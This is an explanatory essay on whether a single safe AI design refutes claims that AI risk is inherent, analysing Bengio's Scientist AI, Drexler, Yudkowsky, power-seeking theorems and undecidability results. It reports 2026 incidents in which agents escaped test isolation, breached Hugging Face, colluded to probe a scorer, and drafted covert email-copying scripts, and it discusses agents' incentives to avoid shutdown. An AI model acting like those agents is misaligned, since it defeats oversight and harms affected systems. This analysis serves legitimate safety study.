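# Whether One Safe Design Shows That AI Risk Is Not Inherent

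## The dispute and the terms it uses

Some researchers hold that sufficiently advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is inherently dangerous, meaning that it brings a risk of catastrophe, up to human extinction, no matter who builds it or how. Others respond that a particular kind of AI would be safe, such as a program that answers questions and pursues no goals. They conclude that the danger comes from how people build AI, and that builders could avoid it.

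The worry that machines will take control is about as old as the field of AI. Alan Turing wrote around 1951 that "we should have to expect the machines to take control", and in 1970 Life magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, one of AI's founders, saying something similar. The engineer K. Eric Drexler cites both men to disagree with them. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, Drexler (2025) sees "no need to package intelligence in an entity". He suggests that competing AI models could propose plans, humans with AI advisers could choose among them, and specialised systems could carry them out and check the results, so that no single machine would be in a position to take over. Drexler says that around 1990 Minsky urged him to publish the idea of getting trustworthy answers from AI systems that check one another.

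Yoshua Bengio, whose neural network research helped make today's AI possible, gives a different reply of the same form. In 2025 he launched a nonprofit, LawZero, to build what he calls Scientist AI, a system that would predict and explain without acting on its own. TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy* (2025) reported his view that people can have the benefits of AI without machines that act independently.

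### The argument in three steps

Stripped down, the exchange runs like this:

1. One side claims that the risk of catastrophe is inherent in AI.
2. The other side produces a design that is AI and lacks the risk.
3. So the risk is not inherent in AI.

Let $A(x)$ mean "x is an AI" and $R(x)$ mean "x carries the risk". Read as a statement about every AI, the claim that AI risk is inherent is $\forall x\,(A(x) \rightarrow R(x))$, and the reply offers a design $d$ for which $A(d)$ is true and $R(d)$ is false. Nobody disputes that such a design would refute the claim. Eliezer Yudkowsky, now one of the best-known people warning that AI is dangerous, once used the same logic against people who said a friendly AI was impossible: "It only takes a single counterexample to falsify a universal quantifier." Yampolskiy (2020) quotes the passage in *On Controllability of AI* before arguing that friendly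 AI is impossible anyway.

The disagreement is over what the steps of the argument mean, partly because "inherent" is ambiguous. Calling a risk inherent may mean that every possible AI carries it, or only that AI tends to carry it unless someone takes special care. One safe example counts much less against the second claim.

People also disagree about how capable a safe design must be to count as a counterexample. Yampolskiy grants that a program for playing tic-tac-toe is "in every sense fully controllable, explainable and safe", but his claim concerns advanced AI, so a counterexample must be advanced too. His paper concentrates on the hardest case, a machine far beyond human intelligence that keeps improving itself, because he expects technological progress to force people to face it eventually.

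### Kinds of system

A *narrow system*, such as a chess program, is competent in only one domain, though it may far exceed human ability there. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term "general-purpose AI" for models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. The chatbots that hundreds of millions of people use every week are general-purpose AI. A *superintelligence* is a general system that greatly exceeds humans at nearly every intellectual task, and the gravest claims of inherent risk are about superintelligence or something close to it.

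An *agentic system* selects actions for their expected effects on the world, to reach goals, while a *non-agentic system* does not. A weather model, for example, computes the chance of rain without considering whether the forecast will keep people at home. The LawZero paper *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) distinguishes honestly predicting what agents will do from being an agent that makes predictions to influence what happens.

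The technology industry uses "agent" more loosely, for a language model that can plan and use tools such as a web browser or a command line. Taking away a model's tools does not by itself make it non-agentic in the strict sense. A chatbot with no tools can still be agentic in that sense if its training has shaped its answers to win the user's approval, since it then produces whichever answer has a certain effect on the user.

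The definition of generality also does not include agency. A chess program is narrow but agentic, because it picks each move for its effect on the game. A machine that could answer any scientific question but pursued no goals would be general and non-agentic. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the word "oracle" for question-answering systems, and Drexler uses it in this non-agentic sense. Much of the dispute is about whether anyone can build a general, non-agentic system.

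### Kinds of harm

Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use, or *misuse*, is harm that people do with an AI system on purpose, such as fraud or a cyberattack. Systemic risks, such as disruption of the labour market and a loss of human autonomy, come from how a whole society adopts the technology. Malfunctions include ordinary unreliability and *loss of control*, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot correct or stop them. Researchers call the fault underlying loss of control *misalignment*, meaning that the system behaves in ways, or pursues ends, that its developers did not intend.

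The dispute over inherent risk is mainly about loss of control, and most designs proposed as safe are meant to prevent it. A design can fully prevent loss of control without reducing other harms. Drexler concedes that a guarantee that AI systems behave well would not be enough for safety, because the humans who deploy them might be incompetent or malicious. Bengio made the same concession in CBS News' interview *We're racing towards huge dangers* (2026), where he said that even if misalignment were solved, people would still have to be kept from using very powerful AI against each other. A claim that a design is safe therefore needs to specify which harms it is safe from.

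### Inherent and operational risk

An *inherent risk* comes with any AI of a given kind or capability, whatever its design. An *operational risk* comes from how people train, deploy or manage present systems, and they could remove it by doing so differently.

Whether a risk counts as inherent depends on which kind of thing one has named. A leaking hose on a gas cooker is an operational risk, because a fitter can replace the hose. The open flame is an inherent risk of gas cookers, because every gas cooker has one however careful the owner is. But it is not inherent in cookers in general, since induction hobs have no flame. Writers on AI frequently leave it unclear whether they mean all AI, all superintelligence, or all systems that developers train in the present way.

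### The incidents of 2026

These distinctions had little practical importance until AI systems began to break into other people's computers. OpenAI reports in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that during internal tests of hacking ability in July 2026, its models got around the controls that cut them off from the internet. They compromised OpenAI's own research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Three outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research, organisations that study dangerous behaviour in AI, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the incident. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised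 message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'* (2026) reports that on 18 November OpenAI disclosed a later incident, in which an agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but never ran them. The company suspected, but was not certain, that the behaviour came from training meant to make models *resist* malicious instructions hidden in their input. The article also quotes Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, who counts the July events as a significant loss of control. Those events fall short of the full definition because OpenAI did eventually stop the agents, which nobody could do in the catastrophic case.

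Much in the July record fits an operational explanation. The models ran under reduced safeguards and could leave messages for each other through a shared software server. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. The test was also badly suited to models that rarely give up. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. On this account, better isolation, better monitoring and a fairer test would do much to reduce the risk.

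Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports researchers' view that better security controls alone will not prevent incidents like the break-in at Hugging Face as agents grow more capable. Ten days before that break-in began, the UN (2026) released a preliminary report in which its scientific panel on AI warned that safeguards cannot keep pace with capabilities. OpenAI concluded that alignment had failed as much as security had, according to CyberScoop's report on the company's findings (2026). In its training records, OpenAI found that attempts to cheat, such as searching for hidden files or probing the limits of the tools, had become more frequent during a training run that fed into the model chiefly responsible. The training then reinforced this behavior. That places part of the cause well before anyone put the model in a sandbox, although OpenAI says only that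 this "may have contributed".

### Bengio's diagnosis

In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, a post of 11 September 2026, Bengio blames the two-stage process that companies use to train all their most advanced models. In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to imitate an enormous amount of human writing. The people who wrote that text had goals, and the model picks up those goals through the patterns it learns. The second stage, reinforcement learning, is a process of trial and error that makes behaviour more likely if it scores well and less likely if it scores badly. Developers use it to train models to reason towards answers that a program can check, to complete tasks with tools, and to behave in ways that human raters approve of.

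According to Bengio, training produces a system that acts as if rewards were still arriving. It searches for the actions most likely to achieve its goals, including goals nobody specified. He stresses that words like "seek" are shorthand for this mechanism and imply nothing about consciousness. Staying in operation and gaining control are useful for almost any goal, so a goal-seeking system has reason to do both without instruction. The thesis that very different goals give an agent reason to seek the same means is called *instrumental convergence*. A more capable system searches better, so Bengio expects the misbehaviour to grow more severe as capabilities rise, unless developers change the principles of training. In the CBS interview he compared present practice to rewarding drivers for arriving early while putting speed detectors along the highway, so that the drivers learn where the detectors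 are.

Yet he also writes that the misbehaviour "is not inevitable". In the terms above, he regards the risk as operational, though his remedy is much more fundamental than a better sandbox.

Bengio offers his account, which blames the training recipe, as a set of hypotheses. The July attack cannot confirm it over its main rival, the view that the danger lies in advanced AI as such. All the agents involved were trained with the same broad recipe, so both views would have predicted much the same behaviour. A highly capable system trained differently would separate them, and Bengio says that LawZero has turned to shorter-term goals to show that "there is a different way of training AIs". This is why so much of the dispute is about what a single example can show.

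### The parties

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues that people cannot fully control advanced AI and that partial safety is worthless where extinction is possible. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligence built with anything like present techniques would kill everyone, a claim about techniques as well as superintelligence. Bengio holds that the danger comes from goal-seeking and that a predictor without goals would not pose it. Drexler holds that people can organise superhuman capabilities so that no unified agent arises. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, proposes in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human* that society develop powerful AI tools but not systems that combine high autonomy, generality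 and intelligence.

Believing that a safe design exists does little to settle how worried to be. Bengio (2026), in an open letter in *Transformer*, says that he has never been more confident of a path to AI under human control. He also asks researchers to leave the leading AI companies because, he says, those companies are endangering everybody. Drexler draws nearly the opposite lesson from his own safe design. He holds that nobody should argue for restrictions on AI on the ground that survival requires a breakthrough in alignment.

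### Three grades of counterexample

An *existence proof* shows that at least one thing of a given kind exists or could exist. The safe designs that people offer against the claim that AI risk is inherent are existence proofs, some stronger than others.

A *built system* is one that runs and that anyone with access can test, such as Yampolskiy's tic-tac-toe program. Built systems provide the strongest kind of evidence, but those whose safety nobody questions tend to be weak or narrow.

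A *proposed design* is a system that somebody has specified but not yet built at the scale that matters. Scientist AI is an example. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announced a mathematical argument that, under stated conditions, training would be extremely unlikely to turn such a system into a dangerous one. For the argument to apply, a real machine would have to meet those conditions, and it would also have to be good enough at its job. According to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* (2025), Bengio said at LawZero's launch that an AI guarding another AI must be at least as smart as the one it guards. He also said that the aim was to demonstrate the method and so persuade donors, governments or companies to pay for training at the scale of the leading models. LawZero had $30 million at the time, and by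 October 2026 Canada and Germany had committed more than $200 million.

An *in-principle proof* shows that a safe system could exist but doesn't construct one. Mathematics has many such proofs. For example, if a city has more inhabitants than any head has hairs, two of them must have the same number of hairs, but the proof doesn't identify them. Yampolskiy complained in 2020 that he knew of no proof, or even rigorous argument, that the problem of controlling highly intelligent machines is solvable in principle. He noted that computer scientists normally rule out that a problem is unsolvable before they invest in solving it. An in-principle proof would refute the claim that safe advanced AI is impossible, but it might give engineers no idea how to build it.

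## What "inherent" can mean, and which meanings one safe example refutes

People who call advanced AI inherently dangerous can mean at least five different things. A single safe system refutes the first claim outright, but several of the writers best known for warning about AI defend one of the others.

### Five claims

All five concern AI above some level of capability $c$, for example the level at which a system does most scientific research better than people do. Let $A_c(x)$ mean "x is an AI above level c" and $G(x)$ mean "x is agentic". $R(x)$ still means "x carries the risk", here the risk of a catastrophic loss of control, and "dangerous" means carrying that risk. The variable $x$ ranges over every system that could exist, including those nobody will ever build.

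1. *The every-AI claim.* Every possible AI above level $c$ is dangerous: $\forall x\,(A_c(x) \rightarrow R(x))$.
2. *The every-agent claim.* Every possible agentic AI above level $c$ is dangerous: $\forall x\,(A_c(x) \wedge G(x) \rightarrow R(x))$.
3. *The most-systems claim.* Most possible AIs above level $c$ are dangerous, or most of the goals that such an AI could have would make it so: $\mu(\{x : A_c(x) \wedge R(x)\}) > \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mu(\{x : A_c(x)\})$, where $\mu$ is some way of counting or weighting the possibilities.
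4. *The current-methods claim.* The methods that developers now use produce dangerous systems by default. If $T(x)$ means "developers made x with current methods and took no special precautions", then $P(R(x) \mid A_c(x) \wedge T(x))$ is close to 1.
5. *The every-world claim.* Any world in which AI above level $c$ is widely available contains at least one dangerous system: $\forall w\,(W_c(w) \rightarrow \exists x\,(I(x,w) \wedge A_c(x) \wedge R(x)))$, where $W_c(w)$ means that such AI is widely available in world $w$, and $I(x,w)$ means that $x$ exists there.

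The every-AI claim is the strongest. It implies the other four, but they don't imply it, so someone can reject it and keep the rest. Similarly, a person who learns that one species of wild mushroom is edible can no longer believe that all wild mushrooms are poisonous, but still has good reason not to eat wild mushrooms at random.

### What a safe system does to each claim

If a researcher shows that some system $d$ is above level $c$ and safe, the every-AI claim is false. Because that claim is about possible systems, $d$ can be a built system, a proposed design or only an in-principle possibility, as long as the argument for its safety holds. Some people use undecidability theorems to try to show that no such $d$ exists or that nobody could verify one.

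To refute the every-agent claim, $d$ has to be agentic as well as safe. A non-agentic system such as Scientist AI falls outside that claim. Such an example narrows the danger from AI in general to agentic AI. This tells builders which property to leave out, but it is less help to anyone who wants a machine to run a company or fly a drone, because those jobs consist of acting on the world.

The claim that most possible AI systems are dangerous survives either way, since one safe system cannot overturn a majority. If 999,999 out of a million possible designs are dangerous, finding the safe one does not change the count. But it is unclear how worrying the count is, because that depends on how well developers can steer towards safe designs, which the claim does not cover. Most possible arrangements of steel and cable would fall down, but bridges stay up because engineers do not pick arrangements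 at random.

Whether $d$ is evidence about current methods depends on how developers made it. Bengio wants to train Scientist AI in a different way, so its success would tell us little about what current methods produce. If developers made $d$ with current methods, it is evidence, and we can roughly estimate its strength. Suppose current methods yield a dangerous system either 90% of the time (the harsh hypothesis) or 10% of the time (the mild one). A system picked at random would be safe with probability 0.1 or 0.9 respectively, so one safe system shifts the odds by a factor of nine towards the mild hypothesis. Someone who favoured the harsh hypothesis by nine to one would move to even odds. The factor shrinks quickly if developers tried many times and showed only their best result. In ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one safe system is about 65% even on the harsh hypothesis,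 so a single success shifts the odds by a factor of only about 1.5.

A counterexample to the every-world claim would have to be a whole world where AI above level $c$ is widely available and every such system is safe. One sober driver proves that people can drive sober, but not that any city has roads free of drunk drivers. Even a high rate of safety may not be enough. If each of 500 systems were safe with probability 0.99, independently of the others, the chance that all of them were safe would be below 1%. Copies of one model are far from independent, which makes it more likely that all are safe together and also that many fail together. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne imagine very intelligent AI systems that leave Earth at once and harm nobody. They suggest that the laboratories would then go back to work on systems they could exploit. A safe system would bear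 on the every-world claim only if it displaced the dangerous ones or could stop them.

### A small example of instrumental convergence

The most-systems claim usually rests on instrumental convergence. A toy case shows how such a claim can be true while safe agents exist.

An agent can shut down, which leaves it in one end state for good. Or it can continue, and then it can reach any one of three other end states and stay there. Each end state has a reward, a number measuring how well it meets the agent's goal, and the agent goes wherever the reward is highest. We know nothing about the goal, so we draw the four rewards independently from the same continuous distribution. Ties then have probability zero, and by symmetry each of the four end states is equally likely to come out on top:

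$$P(r_{\text{shutdown}} > \max(r_1, r_2, r_3)) = \tfrac{1}{4}.$$

So the agent does best to shut down in one case out of four. It tends to continue because three of the four outcomes it might prefer require it to keep running, even though nothing in the set-up gives it a survival instinct. With $n$ alternatives to shutdown, the chance that shutting down is best is $1/(n+1)$, so an agent with 999 alternatives would choose to shut down one time in a thousand.

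Counting gives the same answer without probabilities. Four different rewards, say 1, 2, 3 and 4, can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways. The highest reward goes to shutdown in 6 of them and to another end state in 18.

The six agents that shut down willingly refute the claim that every agent resists shutdown, but they don't weaken the claim that most goals give an agent reason to resist it. Anyone who works out the 18 has also found the six, so citing one of them as an objection adds no new information.

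The count also doesn't measure how likely developers are to produce each order, a limit that favours the optimists. If developers managed to give shutdown the highest reward nine times in ten, nine out of ten agents in use would shut down, even though 18 of the 24 orders would still favour carrying on. A *review of debate on instrumental convergence* covers a 2019 argument between Yann LeCun, Anthony Zador, Stuart Russell and Bengio. The reviewer complains that none of them saw that they should have been arguing about how probable it is that seeking power is optimal, given the environment and what one believes about the agent's objective.

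### What Turner and colleagues proved

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) turned the toy case into a general theorem. The theorem is about *Markov decision processes*, a standard mathematical model of an agent in an environment, with a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, and a rule giving the probability of each next state once the agent acts. A *reward function* assigns a number to every state. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and an *optimal* policy collects as much reward as the environment allows. A discount rate $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count. At $\gamma = 0$ only the next step matters, and at $\gamma = 1$ only the long-run average does.

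Their sense of "most" generalises the count of 24. They take a reward function, permute its rewards among the states in every possible way, and call the resulting set an *orbit*. Applied to single reward functions, option $a$ is optimal for most of them, compared with option $b$, if in every orbit

$$\#\{a \text{ is optimal and } b \text{ is not}\} \;\geq\; \#\{b \text{ is optimal and } a \text{ is not}\}.$$

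The result about shutdown concerns agents that maximise average reward. Suppose such an agent can reach several states in which it could stay forever. Turner and colleagues prove that, for any given one of these states, most reward functions make it optimal to end up elsewhere. If the state is a spot on the floor, a robot will tend not to stay there forever, though it may still cross it. But an agent cannot leave shutdown, so it can avoid ending up there only by never entering. They illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man. If a ghost catches the player, the game ends on a single frozen screen, while a player who stays alive can still reach thousands of other outcomes. Most reward functions therefore make it optimal to avoid the ghost, including a great many that are unrelated to the game's score.

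The general guarantee is weaker than the 18 to 6 majority in the toy case. In every orbit, the count for avoiding a given end state is at least as high as the count for reaching it, and if there are at least three end states, it is higher in some orbits. The size of the majority depends on the environment.

They also define power, as the average over reward functions of how well the agent could do from a given state:

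$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\!\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right].$$

Here $R(s)$ is the reward in state $s$, and $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the most reward, with later reward discounted, that an agent with reward function $R$ can collect starting from $s$. In the toy case, if each state's reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and only the long run counts, the power of the shutdown state is 1/2, the average of one draw. The power of a state from which the agent can still choose among the other three is 3/4, the average of the best of three draws. Keeping options open usually goes with more power and with doing better, but not always. Turner and colleagues give an environment where the move that leads to more power, 3/4 against 2/3, is optimal for only a third of reward functions.

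The assumptions matter when applying this result to real machines. It assumes that the environment is finite, that the agent can observe it fully, and that the agent's policy is optimal, which trained policies rarely are. The shutdown result also needs a patient agent. At $\gamma = 0$ an agent cares only about its next step, so it compares only the two possible next states. If their rewards come from the same distribution, it is as likely to prefer one as the other. In the toy case, such an agent would show no tendency to avoid shutdown, even though it has a goal.

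Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to hold under more realistic conditions, but they say they have not proved that superintelligent AI will seek power. They also acknowledge that some permutations may be more likely than others in practice, because designers try to write good reward functions, but reply that a reward function with no incentive for harmful power-seeking may be hard to find.

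Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, argues that the leading theorems of this kind face five challenges. He also argues more broadly that the leading defences of instrumental convergence do not show that AI systems would seek so much power that they disempower humanity, as the argument for catastrophe requires. This seems right about the theorem on its own. Pac-Man avoids the ghost without taking over anything, and Turner and colleagues write that they do not yet formally understand when power-seeking disempowers other agents.

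Turner now thinks the theorems are informative about the goals a system uses in its own planning, not about optimal policies for the reward function that developers train it on. One can reply that developers often use training algorithms that provably reach the optimal policy eventually. Anyone who expects a system to be safe only because its training stops short of the optimum would then need a good explanation of why it stops in a safe place. Either way, the theorems support a version of the most-systems claim for idealised agents. Deriving the current-methods claim from that version requires a further premise about which goals training tends to produce.

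### Where Omohundro, Bostrom and Yudkowsky stand

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argues that certain "drives" will appear in sufficiently advanced AI systems "of any design". He defines a drive as a tendency that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", so his view is weaker than the every-AI claim. In his example, a robot whose only goal is to play good chess could use money to buy tutoring and computing power, and nothing in that goal rules out robbing people at a cash machine to get it. He concludes that intelligent systems need careful design. His argument also starts from goal-seeking systems, so it doesn't cover designs that don't seek goals. Benson-Tilsen and Soares, in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, add the words "by default" when they restate his view.

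On this reading, a safe design that works by suppressing the drives is consistent with Omohundro's argument, and a non-agentic oracle falls outside it. A counterexample would have to be a highly capable, goal-seeking system that lacks the drives even though nobody did anything to remove them.

Whether the drives are as strong as he thinks is a separate question. He relies on a theorem about *expected utility*, the average value of an action's possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. An agent whose choices cannot be described as maximising expected utility can be exploited, and in some circumstances will predictably lose assets for nothing. *AI prediction case study 5* points out that this does not show an AI will be driven to become a maximiser. Working out the expected utility of every action is impractical in the real world, so the benefits are only partly available. Becoming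 a maximiser also has a drawback, because such an agent sacrifices whatever its utility function leaves out.

Bostrom's 2012 paper *The Superintelligent Will* contains two theses that people often run together. The *orthogonality thesis* is that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any goal. Leaving out the "more or less", and writing $\Diamond$ for "it is possible that":

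$$\forall k\,\forall g\;\Diamond\,\exists x\,(\text{level}(x) = k \,\wedge\, \text{goal}(x) = g).$$

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal. He uses it against the idea that a sufficiently intelligent machine would see what is good and do it. That idea is also a universal claim (every AI above some level is safe), and a possible superintelligence with a pointless or harmful goal is a counterexample to it. The thesis also allows a superintelligence whose overriding goal is to shut down when someone asks. A harmless-sounding goal like playing chess may not make an agent safe, but some goals directly rule out the harm. Unless all of these goals are among the exceptions that "more or less" allows, anyone who uses the thesis to argue that AI is dangerous must also accept that some possible AI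 agents are safe, and therefore that it is false that every AI, or even every agent, is dangerous.

Bostrom introduces the danger with his other thesis, instrumental convergence. He says that certain means would help with "a wide range of final goals" in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. This is close to the most-systems claim, and exceptions do not refute it. Power as such plays little explicit part in either his paper or Omohundro's, according to *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), but it became central in later work. The means they list, such as resources and information, are ways of getting power.

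Yudkowsky is the most pessimistic of the three, and also the most explicit that he is not claiming impossibility. *AGI Ruin*, an essay on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's website, lists his reasons to expect artificial general intelligence to kill everyone. Before the list, he writes, "None of this is about anything being impossible in principle." He thinks that if people had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, with all the simple ideas that work, they could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He compares this to the history of neural networks, which at first mostly used the sigmoid, a complicated function that transmitted the training signal badly through many layers. Researchers took decades to find a much simpler function, $\max(x, 0)$, that worked far better.

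He complains that nobody has the textbook, and that people must get the hard part right on the first attempt that could kill them. He limits the claim to "the techniques we actually have". He does not ask for perfection, and says he would accept a powerful AI with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people. His main thesis is therefore a current-methods claim. A proof that some safe superintelligence could exist would not count against it, because he has already granted that, but a method engineers could use now to build one would.

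Yudkowsky also defends something like the every-world claim. He says that people who only need an object that does nothing dangerous could try a sponge, but the sponge would not stop another company from building something lethal a few months later.

The central sentence of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which Kraus (2025) quotes in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, is also limited to current techniques. Read strictly, it is a universal claim about superintelligence built with those techniques, so a single safe one would refute it. But if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, nobody would survive the experiment. Kraus replies that they do not show why there should be a clean break between AI weak enough to study safely and AI strong enough to kill everyone. If there is no such break, tests on weaker systems can build up evidence step by step. In MIRI's essay, Yudkowsky expects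 many problems, including deliberate deception of the programmers, to appear only at dangerous levels of capability. If so, a record of safe weaker systems would be poor evidence that stronger ones will be safe.

### Requiring an outcome and being compatible with it

Philosophers of technology had a similar argument about earlier technologies. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, Winner (1980) distinguished two ways a technology could be inherently political. It may *require* a particular political arrangement. His clearest case is the atom bomb, which is so lethal that a strict, centralised chain of command has to control it. Or a technology may be *strongly compatible* with an arrangement without requiring it. Advocates of solar energy made this kind of claim when they called it democratic, since small, scattered installations let communities run their own supply.

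One example can refute a claim that a technology requires something, but it barely weakens a claim that the technology is strongly compatible with it. If some country safely kept its atom bombs under the control of town meetings, Winner's claim about the bomb would be wrong. A large solar plant under a dictatorship would not refute the claim that solar energy is strongly compatible with democracy, because nobody claimed that solar energy requires democracy. The every-AI claim is about what AI requires. The most-systems and current-methods claims are closer to strong compatibility, meaning that danger comes easily with the technology and avoiding it takes effort.

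Winner also distinguished conditions inside a technical system from conditions outside it. A factory may need a foreman to run, which is an internal condition, while any need for the surrounding society to be authoritarian would be an external one. The every-world claim is about external conditions because it concerns which other systems people will build, and a safe design may have no influence over that.

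The difference affects what people can choose. If a technology requires a bad outcome, they can only choose whether to have the technology, but if it is merely compatible with that outcome, they can also choose among designs, including a safe one.

### Sentences that survive exceptions

Part of the confusion comes from grammar. "AI is dangerous" is what linguists call a *generic*, a generalization without a word like "all" or "most". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generic Generalizations* describes how oddly generics behave. "Tigers are striped" is true although some tigers have no stripes, and "ticks carry Lyme disease" is true although only about 1% of ticks do. Yet "books are paperbacks" is false, even though more than 80% of books are. So a generic means neither "all" nor "most".

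The tick example suggests that danger makes a difference, and experiments support this. When people learn what share of an unfamiliar kind of animal has some property, many accept the generic at 50%, 30% or even 10%, especially if the property is dangerous. But when people hear the generic first and then guess the share, they guess very high, often 100%. A speaker can therefore say "AI is dangerous" because of a few alarming systems, and a listener can take this to mean that practically all AI is dangerous. A safe AI would refute the listener's interpretation but not the speaker's claim.

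Careful wording only partly prevents misunderstanding, because adults and small children often remember a sentence containing "all", "most" or "some" as a generic, a general statement with no quantifier. Someone who reads that most reward functions make avoiding shutdown optimal may well remember, a month later, that AI resists being switched off.

Evidence can refute a generic. "Snakes are slimy", for example, is false however many people believe it. But a single exception usually isn't enough, which is why an albino tiger doesn't refute "tigers are striped". On one family of theories, that sentence means that a tiger has stripes if it develops normally, and the albino didn't. A safe AI could be a similar exception if it is safe only because its builders made an unusual effort. Whether that effort is unusual depends on what developers normally do, which they could change.

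The philosopher Sally Haslanger raises a different problem with generics. She argues that even if most women in some society defer to men, the sentence "women are submissive" is misleading, because it suggests that submissiveness is in women's nature, when social circumstances produced it and could change. Pointing to one woman who defers to nobody would be a weak reply, since the sentence allows for exceptions. A better reply would identify the circumstances and show that the behaviour goes away when they change.

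The word "inherent" explicitly places the risk in AI's nature, so the same kind of reply applies to AI. If a safe design differs from dangerous systems in many ways, the source of the danger remains unclear. A good test of Bengio's diagnosis therefore needs a system that is as capable as the dangerous ones but trained differently.

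## Impossibility theorems and proofs that a safe system is possible in principle

Nobody can test every possible AI, so the claim that all AIs above some level of capability are dangerous needs another kind of support, which mathematics might provide. Computer scientists have known since the 1930s that no program can do certain tasks, and some writers argue that guaranteeing the safety of advanced AI is one of them. Others have tried to prove that a safe superintelligence is possible, even if nobody knows how to build one.

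### Who has to prove what

Yampolskiy complains that nobody has shown the control problem to be solvable, which puts the burden of proof on those who believe it is. He borrows Yudkowsky's distinction between two things people mean by "impossible". They may have a mathematical proof from stated axioms, or they may be unable to see a way. Yampolskiy wants a proof of the first kind, although Yudkowsky said he had only ever meant that he couldn't see a way.

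He defines the problem as how humanity can "remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence". He doubts that it has a complete solution. Confinement, off switches and other limits on what a machine can do are temporary measures at best, he writes, and developers would probably have to build in harmless motives from the start. He expects that people can make AI safer but never completely safe, and he doesn't consider that enough.

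The lack of a proof that a safe system is possible doesn't support any of the five readings of "inherent", since failing to prove that something can be done is different from proving that it can't. Computer scientists also don't always wait for such proofs. Since the 1970s, cryptographers have protected messages with systems that rely on large numbers being hard to factor, which nobody has proved. Yampolskiy's demand makes more sense as a rule about conduct. Anyone who proposes to expose the whole world to a risk should give an argument that the risk is acceptable, whatever turns out to be true about AI.

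His conclusion, that advanced AI can't be fully controlled, is a version of the every-AI claim. But his threshold for danger is so low that a machine with a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe fails his standard, as does one with an even chance. One definition of the control problem that he collects is closer to the every-world claim, since it requires control over all advanced AI on the ground that a single escaped system could be a threat.

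Yampolskiy's later work is more cautious about what mathematicians have proved. In *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) list several dozen impossibility results and mark which ones have proofs. They mark the uncontrollability of AI as proved, but not rigorously, and only "under degenerate conditions", meaning extreme special cases. They conclude that the limits of deduction rule out a 100% guarantee of security. A system without that guarantee can still be very unlikely to hurt anyone.

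### Rice's theorem

Many of these arguments rest on a theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It concerns properties of what a program does, as opposed to how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program has the property.

Suppose an engineer has a checker that reads the code of any program and always answers correctly whether running it would cause harm. For any program $P$, the engineer can write a new program $Q$ that runs $P$ in complete isolation and then, once $P$ finishes, opens the gates of a dam. $Q$ causes harm exactly when $P$ finishes, so the engineer could find out whether $P$ ever finishes by giving $Q$ to the checker. But Turing proved in 1936 that no program can answer that question, known as the *halting problem*, for every $P$, so the checker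 can't exist.

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) gives a more intuitive version. Suppose an AI model contains a copy of the checker and runs it on the model's own code. The model then misbehaves if the checker approves it and behaves well if the checker rejects it, so the checker is wrong either way. Earlier, *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca and colleagues, 2021) used the halting problem and Rice's theorem to argue that no general procedure can decide whether an AI would harm people, or whether people could contain it.

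None of this implies that nobody can prove a particular program safe. Let $S(p)$ mean "program p is safe", and let $V$ stand for a checker that always gives an answer. Rice's theorem gives

$$\neg\exists V\,\forall p\,\big(V(p)=\text{yes} \leftrightarrow S(p)\big),$$

which denies that one checker works for all programs. It leaves open that thousands of programs have proofs of safety. It also leaves room for a checker that is never wrong but sometimes answers "don't know". Developers could use such a checker by refusing to run anything it fails to approve. They would lose some harmless programs, much as a cautious engineer loses some sound bridges by refusing to build any bridge she can't analyse.

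### A program that anyone could check

A program could control a boiler valve by reading ten sensors, each either on or off, and outputting "open", "close" or "hold" based only on the current readings. The valve must never open while two particular sensors are both on.

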